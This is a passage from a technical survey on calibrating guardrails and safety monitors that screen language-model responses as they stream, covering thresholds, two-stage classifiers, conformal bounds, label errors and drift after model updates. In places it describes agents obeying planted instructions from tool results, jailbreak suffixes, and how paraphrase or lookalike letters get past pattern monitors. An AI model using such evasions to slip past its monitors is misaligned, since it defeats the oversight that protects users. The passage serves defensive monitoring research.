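By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to a threshold on the evidence. With a share $\pi$ of unsafe responses, halting is cheaper when the evidence exceeds

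$$\frac{c_F}{c_R}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

If one response in 1,000 is unsafe and releasing an unsafe response is 20 times as harmful as a false halt, the threshold that minimises harm is about 50. The threshold of 20 that gives a 5% false alarm bound would minimise harm only if releasing an unsafe response were about 50 times as harmful as a false halt.

To choose their probes' thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the false positive rate on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, the miss rate a weight of 5 and the false positive rate on harmless security questions a weight of 2. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, an extra percentage point of false positives affects 999 times as many prompts as an extra point of misses. The weights of 50 and 5 then imply that one missed attack is about as bad as 100 false alarms, even though the false positive rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate.

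The operator can also let the response run until the next check. Foo and Chang include this choice through a *Bellman recursion*, which works backwards from the last stage. In the guardrail's terms, let $c_w$ be the cost of waiting for one more check. The lowest expected cost at check $k$ is

$$V_k = \min\big\{(1-p_k)\,c_F,\;\; p_k\,c_R,\;\; c_w + \mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}]\big\},$$

where the three terms are the costs of halting, releasing and waiting. At the last check, only the first two remain.

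If $c_F = 1$, $c_R = 20$ and a response has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the expected loss is 0.90 from halting now and 2 from releasing. The table shows what one more independent check would do.

| | Flags 80% of unsafe, 5% of safe | Flags 60% of unsafe, 20% of safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being unsafe after a flag | 64%: halt | 25%: halt |
| Chance of being unsafe after a pass | 2.3%: release | 5.3%: halt |
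| Expected cost, before the cost of waiting | 0.445 | 0.90 |

Waiting is worthwhile with the stronger guardrail if the loss from waiting is less than 0.455. A single check with the weaker guardrail can't change the decision, because the probability stays above 4.8% even after a pass.

Two checks by the weaker guardrail could change the decision, however. Two passes bring the probability down to 2.7%, and a rule that halts at the first flag and releases after two passes has an expected loss of 0.644, not counting the loss from waiting. Since the second wait happens only after a pass, this rule beats halting now if each wait adds less than about 0.145 to the loss. An operator who looks only one check ahead would then halt too early. Foo and Chang acknowledge this limitation in their own calculations, which treat the next stage as the last.

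Foo and Chang's results on patient data show why better predictions alone don't justify waiting. For heart disease, adding imaging to an exercise test raised the AUC from 0.861 to 0.898. But it reduced the loss from wrong decisions by only 0.008, from 0.424 to 0.416, while the extra procedure added a loss of 0.04. For breast cancer, a fuller review of the tissue sample reduced the loss from wrong decisions from 0.154 to 0.086 and added only 0.03, so waiting was worthwhile. Foo and Chang chose the losses assigned to the procedures for illustration, and other values could change both recommendations.

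For a guardrail, the downside of waiting depends on what the user sees in the meantime. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) describes monitoring during generation as a trade-off in which fewer users get a refusal at the start, but some see harmful text before the alarm. If the operator displays text at once, waiting risks exposing the user to harmful text, and this risk grows with the probability that the response is unsafe. If the operator withholds the text until the next check, waiting only delays the response, which mostly affects users with safe responses.

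### How many halts are correct?

Precision, the share of halts that are correct, depends on the share $\pi$ of unsafe responses as well as on the detection rate $D$ and the false alarm rate $F$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Suppose one response in 1,000 is unsafe and the monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. Out of a million responses, it halts 900 of the 1,000 unsafe ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones, so about 8% of its halts are correct. If one response in 100 were unsafe, about 48% of the same monitor's halts would be correct.

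Tests often contain a much higher share of unsafe cases than real use does. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI agents that break their rules, reports that its best monitor detected 95.4% of violations with a 5.6% false positive rate, and that 60% of the monitor's alerts were correct. Violations made up 8.1% of that test set. If they made up 0.1%, a monitor with the same detection and false positive rates would be correct in only 1.7% of its alerts.

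Precision also has to be read alongside the miss rate, because a monitor can have high precision by flagging only the most blatant cases. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) therefore reports both, with precision calculated for a setting where 8% of cases are unethical. The models whose precision was better than chance still missed more than a quarter of the unethical cases.

A monitor with low precision can still be halting at the right rate. In the example above, it makes about 11 false halts for each correct one, so halting is worthwhile overall if releasing an unsafe response does more harm than 11 false halts. But the 8% chance that a halted response is unsafe is an average that includes blatant cases, and the chance may be much lower for responses that barely reach the threshold. Raising the threshold could then prevent more harm from false halts than it adds from missed unsafe responses.

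At this base rate and detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of the halts to be correct. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence takes at least 3,300 safe calibration responses. Another way to make half of the halts correct is to run a second check on flagged responses.

### A cheap check followed by a stronger one

Schirmer and colleagues suggest that an alarm could trigger a stronger verifier instead of stopping the output immediately. Large developers already screen traffic in a similar way. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described systems in which a lightweight classifier checks all traffic and a stronger one checks whatever the first flags.

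*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes two consistent designs. In *confirmation*, the stronger model checks only the responses that the first model flags, and the system acts only if both flag the response. In *screening*, the stronger model checks only the responses that the first model passes, and the system acts if either flags the response. As an example, two guardrails might each detect 90% of unsafe responses and falsely flag 1% of safe ones, make one check each, and err independently.

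| | One guardrail | Confirmation | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 81% | 99% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Precision with 1 in 1,000 unsafe | 8% | 89% | 5% |
| Share of responses that need the second guardrail | none | 1.1% | 98.9% |

Confirmation produces such good figures because the two false positive rates multiply. *Agentic Security* (2026) makes the same calculation for tools that search for software vulnerabilities, and warns that the gain shrinks as the stages share errors and disappears when the second copies the first. If the second guardrail repeats half of the first one's false positives and judges the other half independently, the combined false positive rate rises from 0.01% to about 0.5%, and precision falls from 89% to 14%.

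Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Choosing models from different developers may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three frontier models from different providers as judges of which answer is better. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheap specialised judges and large language models also tended to be wrong in the same places, so combining them in two stages gained little. None of these tests used guardrails on partial responses, but the results are a good reason to measure the second stage's errors on the responses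 that the first stage flags.

A second classifier may help more if it uses different information from the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Sharma et al., 2026) compared a probe on the protected model's activations with two separate language-model classifiers. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers. The averages used weights chosen on the test data, which favours the combinations, though equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the classifier.

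A confirmation step can't recover cases that the first stage misses. *WebOverlay* (2026) shows this on a different task, detecting pop-ups on web pages. A low-compute first stage that forwarded 75% of the pages missed 14% of the true cases, and it had to forward 99% to catch them all. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold and scores that separate true cases from the rest well.

Sharma and colleagues set the first threshold of their initial two-stage system so low that it flagged the vast majority of their red-team examples. They set the second threshold so that the second classifier, running alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of user conversations. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. In their final system, the first stage is a probe that sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of the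 two stages' scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

The final system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the group's 2025 system. The initial two-stage version flagged slightly fewer, 0.036%, but needed about eight times as much computing power as the final system. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the initial one. Those counts are too small to show which is more robust.

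Kramár and colleagues apply two thresholds to the first score, which comes from a probe. Their system accepts the probe's classification when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, it had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. The error bars overlap widely, so the reduction in error is less certain than the saving. The same design would suit the operator whose two targets require thresholds of 0.82 and 0.74, with a stronger guardrail classifying the responses whose highest score falls between them.

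### What needs recalibrating

When a second guardrail must confirm the first one's flags, the system halts only if the second guardrail flags a prefix, so a false alarm bound for the second guardrail alone also covers the combined system. The operator can change the first guardrail's threshold without breaking that bound. However, the change affects the detection rate, so a bound on missed detections requires replaying unsafe responses through both guardrails.

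The other designs also need a new false alarm calibration. Screening can halt a response without the second model's agreement, and so can Kramár and colleagues' two-threshold rule. In Sharma and colleagues' final system, the probe contributes to the score used for the final decision. In each case, the operator can fix the rule for sending responses to the second model, replay whole safe responses through the complete system and calibrate the last threshold on the results.

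The second guardrail's probabilities also need adjusting. In the confirmation example, 0.1% of all responses are unsafe, but 8% of those that reach the second guardrail are. A second guardrail calibrated for general traffic will underestimate the risk in the responses it receives unless it accounts for the first flag.

The range of scores treated as uncertain also has to change with the threshold. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a threshold lowered to 0.15. A margin of 0.15 on either side would forward every score from 0 to 0.30, including most of the clearly safe ones, while a margin of 0.05 would forward only scores from 0.10 to 0.20.

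Faulkner and colleagues trained separate models to estimate whether a guardrail's verdict was correct, so that an operator could send doubtful verdicts to a stronger evaluator. On unfamiliar datasets, the estimates were useful for ranking verdicts, but even the best-calibrated model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, so they recommend choosing the cut-off from measured error rates instead of the models' stated probabilities. Keeping the error rate among accepted verdicts at 15% meant accepting only 38% to 52% of all verdicts, depending on the guardrail. The stronger evaluator would have had to judge the rest, so two-stage checking can save little when the first guardrail is weak.

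## What is guaranteed when a model supplies the labels?

Labelling thousands of responses by hand is slow, so developers often use a language model or another guardrail instead. A bound calibrated on these labels limits errors measured against them. It may not limit the errors a person would find, depending on how often the labelling model is wrong and on which responses.

### Rewriting a flagged claim

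*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a guardrail both to steer a language model and to measure how safe the resulting text is. When the guardrail flags a passage, the algorithm deletes it and the language model writes a new one.

The algorithm works on *claims*, which are roughly sentences. A claim ends once it has reached a minimum length and the language model assigns a high enough probability to a full stop or line break. The guardrail then scores the whole prefix, and the algorithm subtracts the probability of the most likely unsafe category from the probability of "safe". If the difference is no larger than a set margin, the model rewrites the latest claim. For example, with probabilities of 0.70 for "safe" and 0.20 for "violence", the difference is 0.50, so the model rewrites the claim if the margin is 0.60 but not if it is 0.40. If the model gets stuck, the algorithm perturbs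 the model's stored internal state to produce more varied text.

A false alarm therefore leads to a rewrite instead of ending the response. But an operator who streams the text has to hold back each claim until it passes.

### Two certificates for an average score

The risk of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the guardrail's own probability that it isn't safe:

$$R_G(x,y) = 1 - G(\text{safe} \mid x, y).$$

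The first certificate is an upper limit on this risk for one setting of the algorithm. The operator runs the algorithm on $N$ calibration prompts and averages the risks to get $\hat R$. The limit is the smallest $b$ above $\hat R$ that satisfies

$$\min\left\{e^{-N h(\hat R,\,b)},\;\; e\,P\big(\text{Bin}(N,b) \le \lceil N\hat R\rceil\big)\right\} \le \delta,$$

where $h(a,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ and $\text{Bin}(N,b)$ is a binomial count. This is the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound that Schirmer and colleagues also use. With 1,000 prompts, an average risk of 0.10 and 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.12.

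For the second certificate, the operator sets a target risk and looks for settings that meet it. The operator tests, for each candidate setting, the hypothesis that its average risk is above the target, and divides the allowed failure probability among the tests. With ten candidates and 95% confidence overall, a setting needs an average calibration risk of about 0.07 or less to qualify for a target of 0.10.

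Kang and colleagues state in their first theorem that the risk of a response is below the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$, but their proof bounds only the average risk. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 responses have a risk of 1 and the rest have a risk of 0. The average risk of 0.10 is below the limit, which is again 0.12, but only 90% of responses are below it, not the 95% the wording implies. The second theorem has the same problem.

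*C-SafeGen* also claims in its conference abstract to control the risk when queries arrive one after another, but the full paper leaves online certification for future work.

### What rewriting does to the remaining text

A third theorem states that rewriting claims gives the same mix of responses as generating whole responses and discarding those the guardrail rejects. This appears to be false in general. If the language model keeps rewriting a claim until it passes, a response made of claims $c_1, c_2, \dots$ has the probability

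$$\prod_n \frac{p(c_n \mid c_1,\dots,c_{n-1})}{a_n},$$

where $a_n$ is the chance that a claim written at that point passes. Discarding whole responses divides by a single number, the overall share that pass, which is the same for every response. The proof multiplies each term by an extra $a_n$, which cancels the difference.

Research on forcing language models to follow a format has found the same distortion. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a random string of three binary digits that must contain exactly one 1. The three valid strings should each have probability 1/3, but enforcing the rule digit by digit gives 100 a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. *AdapTrack* (2025) derives the general formula.

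The distortion can make a monitored model less safe. Suppose a model starts half its responses with opening A and half with opening B, and the next sentence is harmful 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. The guardrail flags 90% of harmful sentences, never flags a harmless one, and flags neither opening.

| When the guardrail flags the second sentence | Released responses with opening A | Prompts that get a harmful sentence |
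|---|---|---|
| Halt, without showing the sentence | 17% | 5% |
| Discard the response and start again | 17% | 9% |
| Rewrite only that sentence | 50% | 24% |

Each new attempt gives harmful text another chance to get past the guardrail, and rewriting only the sentence keeps the opening that usually leads to harm. If the guardrail gives only yes-or-no verdicts, every released response has a measured risk of 0. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the first certificate would then bound the average risk at 0.3%, even though 24% of responses contain harm.

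The third theorem also assumes that if the guardrail rejects a prefix, it rejects every response that begins with that prefix. A response that quotes a harmful claim to rebut it can break this assumption. Suppose a user asks about a leaflet, and the response quotes the leaflet's claim that drinking diluted bleach cures infections, then explains that this is false and dangerous. The guardrail may reject the prefix that ends with the quotation but accept the complete response. If so, the algorithm deletes the quotation before the model can write the rebuttal, and the user never gets this answer.

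Such cases can be common. The largest finished-text classifier that Li and colleagues ran on prefixes violated the assumption on at least 30% of safe responses, because its false positive rate was that much higher on prefixes than on complete text. These violations affect which safe answers survive, but they don't affect the first two certificates, because those use the scores of the final responses.

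### Results on two sets of harmful requests

Kang and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of harmful requests. They gave each request a suffix optimised to defeat the model's safety training. Claim rewriting had the lowest average risk of the six methods on both benchmarks, and the certified limits were close to the measured averages. Every setting certified for a risk of 0.10 stayed below that risk in testing.

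Rewriting took about 7 seconds per prompt, or less than 5 when the guardrail reused its earlier computations. Generating ten responses and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds and had a higher average risk.

All of these risks are guardrail scores. The tests show that a limit calculated from some prompts held on others, but they don't measure how much harmful text the guardrail missed. The comparison also favours claim rewriting, because the algorithm rewrites text until a guardrail approves it and the experiment then counts guardrail approval as safety. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the classifier's quality and coverage. Labels from humans, or at least from a guardrail not used in the rewriting, would make a better test.

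### An exact guarantee for declared patterns

A monitor can avoid all statistical error if its policy is a list of text patterns. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) studies a monitor of this kind. Each rule has two patterns, and the monitor blocks the response once both have appeared anywhere in the text. The simple method adds each new chunk to a buffer and searches the whole prefix again before releasing the chunk. Frost's monitor instead tracks how much of each pattern has matched, so it reads each character only once.

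Frost proves that the new monitor and repeated searching make the same decision at every chunk and withhold the same chunk, however the text is split. The proof needs no calibration set or assumptions about traffic. Tests of the Python and TypeScript versions found no mismatches in 101,653 cases with a production policy and 100,345 with a public one. For 16,384 characters in chunks of 64, the new monitor took 30 milliseconds and repeated searching took 97, but repeated searching was faster with chunks of 512. Frost ran these tests at the company that develops the monitor, and no outside group had reproduced them.

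The theorem compares two monitors that receive the same chunks, so the decision can still depend on how the text is split. Suppose a rule blocks text that contains both "color" and "shape" as whole words. If "color shapes" arrives as "color ", "shape" and "s", both methods block the second chunk, because the text so far ends in the word "shape". If "shapes" arrives in one piece, neither method blocks anything, and a check of the complete response wouldn't either.

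The guarantee covers only the declared patterns. Paraphrasing the text, or replacing a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet, gets past both methods. Frost therefore presents the monitor as a backstop to other guardrails and makes no claim about how much harmful text it catches. Pattern rules are most useful when the forbidden text has a fixed form, such as an access key.

### Errors in the calibration labels

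For a learned guardrail, the effect of wrong labels depends on which responses they affect. Suppose an operator calibrates a 5% false alarm bound on responses that a model labelled safe, but 4% of them are actually unsafe and 90% of those trigger alarms. The unsafe responses use up $0.04 \times 0.90 = 3.6$ percentage points of the 5% allowance, leaving 1.4 points for the safe ones. In general, if a share $u$ of the calibration set is unsafe and a share $D$ of those responses trigger alarms, the true false alarm rate is

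$$F \le \frac{\alpha - uD}{1-u},$$

which is about 1.5% here. The bound still holds, but the threshold is higher than necessary and misses more unsafe responses. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a version of this formula for calibration sets of any size. The true rate is below the target whenever the mislabelled responses trigger alarms more often than the target rate.

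Mislabelling reduces detection most when the false-alarm target is strict. If the target is 1% and 5% of the calibration set is unsafe responses labelled as safe, at most a fifth of those responses can trigger alarms. If they are typical of unsafe responses, the monitor can catch little more than 20% of unsafe responses overall.

The opposite mistake can break the false alarm bound. Suppose the model labels 5% of truly safe responses unsafe, so they drop out of the calibration set, and all of them would trigger alarms. The monitor also halts up to 5% of the remaining 95%, so the true false alarm rate can reach

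$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.75\%.$$

This risk is realistic because a safe response that looks dangerous to the labelling model may also look dangerous to the guardrail. In the extreme case, the operator labels a response unsafe whenever the guardrail flags it. The labelled-safe set then contains no false alarms, whatever the true false-alarm rate.

For a bound on missed detections, the two mistakes swap roles. The table assumes the same shares of mislabelled responses as above.

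| Mistake by the labelling model | True false alarm rate, 5% target | True missed detection rate, 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| Labels unsafe responses safe | at most 1.5% | up to 9.75% |
| Labels safe responses unsafe | up to 9.75% | at most 1.5% |

Bounds on missed detections deserve more suspicion when a model supplies the labels. A labelling model is likely to miss subtly harmful responses, and the guardrail may miss them too, because language models often make the same errors. Responses mislabelled as safe never enter the unsafe calibration set, so the bound doesn't count them.

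Results are more reassuring when label errors are random. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a system answered only when it could certify a low error rate. With 10% of its calibration labels flipped at random, it never exceeded its error limit, but the share of questions it answered fell from 85% to 8.5%. *SCOPE* (2026), which applies a similar method to models that judge which of two answers is better, also stayed within its limit, but with 20% of labels flipped, many of its configurations accepted almost no judgements.

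Random errors are less dangerous to a false alarm bound than systematic ones because they remove safe responses from the calibration set regardless of their scores, so the remaining ones are still representative. A model's errors, however, tend to fall on particular kinds of text. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims from image descriptions, also kept its bound under random errors, but warns that systematic errors could make the threshold too permissive.

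### What a human-labelled sample can repair

If the main problem is unsafe responses labelled safe, people need to check only the highest-scoring responses in the labelled-safe set. Bashari and colleagues tested this with a 1% target for false alarms on six image datasets in which 5% of the calibration examples were mislabelled outliers.

| Calibration set | True false alarm rate | Detections, relative to no cleaning |
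|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| People check the top 50 scores and remove the outliers | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| All outliers removed | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Top 5% of scores removed without checking | 3.6% | 4.2 |

Checking 50 examples recovered most of the lost detections. Removing the highest-scoring examples without checking them broke the bound, because some of those removed were normal. Fifty randomly chosen examples would have been too few to serve as a separate calibration set, since a 1% target needs at least 99. The method's theorem requires checking at most $\alpha(n+1)$ examples, which is 50 for a 5% target and 1,000 calibration responses.

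This check can't recover safe responses that the model labelled unsafe. To guard against both kinds of mistake, the operator can choose the threshold with model labels and then test it on fresh, randomly chosen responses that people have labelled safe. If at most one of 100 such responses triggers a false alarm, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, whatever errors the model made. But a threshold with a true false alarm rate of 1.5% would pass this test only 56% of the time. With 372 responses, up to 11 false alarms are acceptable, and the same threshold would pass about 99% of the time. If the threshold fails, the operator needs a new sample to test its replacement.

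People can also check the output of a system like C-SafeGen directly. If they find no harm in 299 randomly chosen released responses, the true share of harmful responses is below 1% with 95% confidence. The sample has to include responses that the guardrail passed without a rewrite, because reviewers can't find what the guardrail missed by reading only flagged text. Human reviewers also make mistakes and disagree about borderline cases, so even this bound depends on how they interpret the policy.

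Some operators can't audit their own traffic this way. Faulkner and colleagues note that major AI platforms offer services that bar anyone from reading customers' inputs, and that some arrangements also restrict automated evaluation. The human labels must then come from public datasets or from users who have agreed to a review, and a bound based on them applies to responses from those sources.

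## Does the guarantee hold on live traffic?

A calibrated bound is guaranteed only if live responses come from the same distribution as the calibration responses. Live traffic changes, so the bound can stop holding, and the monitor's scores may not show it.

### What changes after calibration

A change in the mix of topics can raise the false alarm rate. In the earlier toxicology example, the rate was 1% on everyday topics and 41% on toxicology, or 5% overall. If toxicology's share of safe traffic doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises to 9%, even though the guardrail and the responses within each topic stay the same. If no kind of safe response becomes more than $r$ times as common as it was in the calibration data, the false alarm rate can rise to at most $r$ times its old value. This limit doesn't apply when live traffic includes a topic that was missing from the calibration data.

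Kotte tested an extreme case of this on language models that extract information, classify text or answer questions. The system could withhold doubtful outputs, using a threshold calibrated on one dataset and applied to another. The error rate among released outputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. These were hard cases because the model's overall error rate on the new data was already above the target.

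Live responses can also be longer than the calibration responses. If they have twice as many checks, and the second half of the checks is as likely to cause a false alarm as the first, a 5% false alarm rate can rise to as much as 10%.

Repeated attempts also change the traffic. A user whose request the monitor has halted may rephrase it, which adds borderline responses that a calibration set with one response per request wouldn't contain. The chance of at least one miss grows with each unsafe attempt, just as the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each check. With a 5% miss rate and independent misses, at least one of ten unsafe attempts gets through 40% of the time. Users may also adapt to the monitor, so its decisions can change the traffic it scores later.

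### An audit of activation monitors

Gao tested whether certified thresholds still held on new tasks. The AgentDojo monitors scored an AI agent just after it read a tool result containing a planted malicious instruction, and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. Some monitors were probes on the agent's internal activations, and one used only visible information.

One probe averaged the activations over the whole request and had an AUC of 0.92, meaning that a random unsafe attempt had a 92% chance of scoring higher than a random safe one. But at the threshold set for 5% false alarms, this probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once.

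This can happen despite a high AUROC because AUROC averages over every possible threshold. Suppose 8% of safe responses score higher than every unsafe response, and the other 92% score lower than every unsafe response. The AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that halts only 5% of safe responses lies within that top 8%, above every unsafe score, so it detects no unsafe responses. In Gao's test, the AUROC also compared single attempts, while the detection and false alarm rates counted up to ten attempts as one case.

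The other monitors had a different problem at the 10% setting.

| Monitor | False alarms, 5% setting | Detections, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Detections, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible information only | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 (20.0%) | 22 of 38 |
| Activations at the last token | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 (18.7%) | 20 of 38 |
| Both combined | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 (20.0%) | 22 of 38 |
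| Activations averaged over the request | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

For the last-token probe, the 10% threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 safe calibration cases. Gao calculates that if the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The 14 false alarms all scored between the second-highest and fifth-highest calibration scores, a range that held three of the 100 calibration cases.

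This happened with the same agent, benchmark and type of attack, and only the user tasks were new. The calculation assumes independent cases, but cases built on the same user task may have similar scores, which could explain part of the excess. The excess also depends on counting ten attempts per case. When Gao recalibrated with one attempt per case, two of the monitors raised false alarms on three and four of the 34 safe cases (8.8% and 11.8%) at the 10% setting. Gao ran that analysis after the main test and doesn't treat it as a replacement.

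The detection figures are also uncertain. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance but got 38, so the audit labels the AgentDojo test as insufficiently supported. Zero detections in 38 cases is still compatible with a true detection rate of about 9%.

The ST-WebAgentBench probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and lacked a threshold only because there were just 23 independent safe cases, so more safe cases would fix the problem. The missed detections on AgentDojo occurred because safe and unsafe cases had similar scores near the threshold, which more calibration data can't change. Only the excess false alarms at the 10% setting suggest a shift. In the audit's other two settings, refusals and high-stakes requests, the monitors that used activations stayed within their false alarm targets.

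### When the underlying model is updated

A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probe thresholds to flag 1% of safe prompts, then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probes or thresholds. They ran 18 tests on 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters.

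In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after an update, while AUROC fell by only 0.006. The table shows this update and four others.

| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| OLMo-2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71% to 90% | 0.973 to 0.976 |
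| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77% to 84% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.0 | 74% to 70% | 0.979 to 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

(The first ratio is 17.4 instead of 15 because it is an average of ratios over many random splits of the data.)

The last update is the most worrying for safety because the probe caught half as many harmful prompts after it, although it also raised far fewer false alarms.

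The first phase had nine tests, nearly all of which replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. The second phase tested nine updates, mostly between versions that already followed instructions. The rate at least doubled in two of these tests, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other six. The second phase is closer to what the operator of a chat service would face. Shire and Kim caution that the phases also differed in how they formatted the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the difference in results.

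AUROC does not detect these failures because an update can shift the scores of safe and harmful prompts together without changing their ranking. If safe scores follow a bell curve and every score rises by 1.3 standard deviations, a threshold that flagged 1% of safe prompts will flag about 15%. In 57 of 63 comparisons, the change in the mean and spread of the safe scores accounted for the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5.

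These probes scored prompts, not partial responses. A guardrail that reads only text would give the same text the same score after a model update, but the updated model writes different responses, so the guardrail's false alarm rate can change too.

### Recalibration and separate thresholds

Shire and Kim corrected the false positive rate by running stored safe prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold. With 1,000 prompts, the average rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in the first-phase tests. This took no new labels, because a safe prompt is still safe after the update. Resetting the threshold didn't always restore detection. After the worst update, the model caught 35% of harmful prompts at the reset threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

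The stored prompts can also show when a reset is needed. Shire and Kim counted how many crossed the old threshold before and after each update. Across 156 combinations of update and model layer, this check caught 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC caught 2%. The threshold check wrongly flagged 11% of the remaining combinations.

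The reset sets the threshold to give an observed rate of 1%, with no margin for sampling error. Conformal risk control or a high-probability threshold could provide a bound if the stored prompts still represent live traffic and are labeled correctly. When the ten highest-scoring of the 1,000 stored prompts were actually harmful, the reset threshold caught less than 2% of harmful prompts, because those ten accounted for the whole 1% allowance.

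Recalibrating a streaming guardrail takes more work. The stored responses come from the old model, so the operator has to generate new responses to the stored prompts and label them. Using only harmless prompts would make labelling easier, since nearly all the responses would be safe. But it would leave out refusals and careful answers to dangerous requests, which are among the safe responses most likely to cause false alarms.

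Separate thresholds for each topic help when only the mix of topics changes. In the toxicology example, setting each topic's threshold for a 5% rate would keep the overall rate at or below 5%, whatever toxicology's share of traffic. Separate thresholds don't help with a new topic or with changes inside a topic, and each topic needs its own calibration set.

### Halting a response hides its outcome

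Recent traffic is an incomplete source of calibration data because halted responses have no ending to label. If the operator recalibrates only on responses that the monitor released, the highest-scoring safe responses are missing, just as they are when a labelling model wrongly calls them unsafe. As in that case, a 5% target can give a true false alarm rate of 9.75%. If the operator repeats this each month with that month's released responses, the tenth threshold halts 40% of safe responses, even though the measured rate was 5% at every calibration.

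The operator can estimate the false alarm rate by letting the model finish a random sample of halted responses without showing them to the user. Suppose the monitor halts 1,000 of 100,000 responses, the model finishes 200 of them, and reviewers judge 160 to be safe. Then about 800 of the 1,000 halts were false alarms. If nearly all of the 99,000 released responses were safe, the false alarm rate is about 0.8%. The hidden ending may differ from the one the user would have seen, but it has the same chance of being unsafe if the model continues from the same prefix with the same settings. The operator still can't learn what the user would have asked next.

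Measuring missed detections requires a sample of released responses. If one in 10,000 released responses is unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no unsafe responses about 90% of the time.

### One response or the whole stream?

A test can be anytime-valid within one response or across a stream of responses. The two guarantees answer different questions and need different labels.

| | Within one response | Across a stream of responses |
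|---|---|---|
| One observation | The score from one check | One finished, labelled response |
| Null hypothesis | This response is safe | The monitor's false alarm rate is still at most 5% |
| Result of a false alarm | The monitor halts a safe response | The operator recalibrates without need |
| Labels | Safe responses collected before deployment | A continuing random sample, including halted responses |

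With 10,000 safe responses a day, a 5% bound on false alarms within each response allows 500 wrongful halts every day. The drift test's 5% bound covers the whole stream, so the test has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The betting test described earlier can monitor the false alarm rate directly. Each labelled safe response counts as one observation, a halt counts as a flag, and the limit is 5%. The operator recalibrates when the evidence reaches 20. With the best stake, this takes about 43 labelled safe responses on average if the true rate has been 15% from the start, and about 800 if it has been 7%.

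Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, tests for drift in calibration instead. For each prediction, the method calculates the probability that the model had given to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If calibration is stable, the newest value is equally likely to take any rank among the values so far. The test bets against this and averages the evidence over every possible starting point of the drift:

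$$M_t = e_t\,(M_{t-1}+w_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{t(t+1)}.$$

Here $e_t$ is the payoff from the latest bet and $w_t$ is the weight on drift that starts at observation $t$. If the alarm is raised only when $M_t \ge 20$, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound holds however long the stream runs, but drift that starts later needs more evidence to detect. For drift that starts at observation 2,500, the evidence from that point has to reach 125 million to trigger an alarm on its own.

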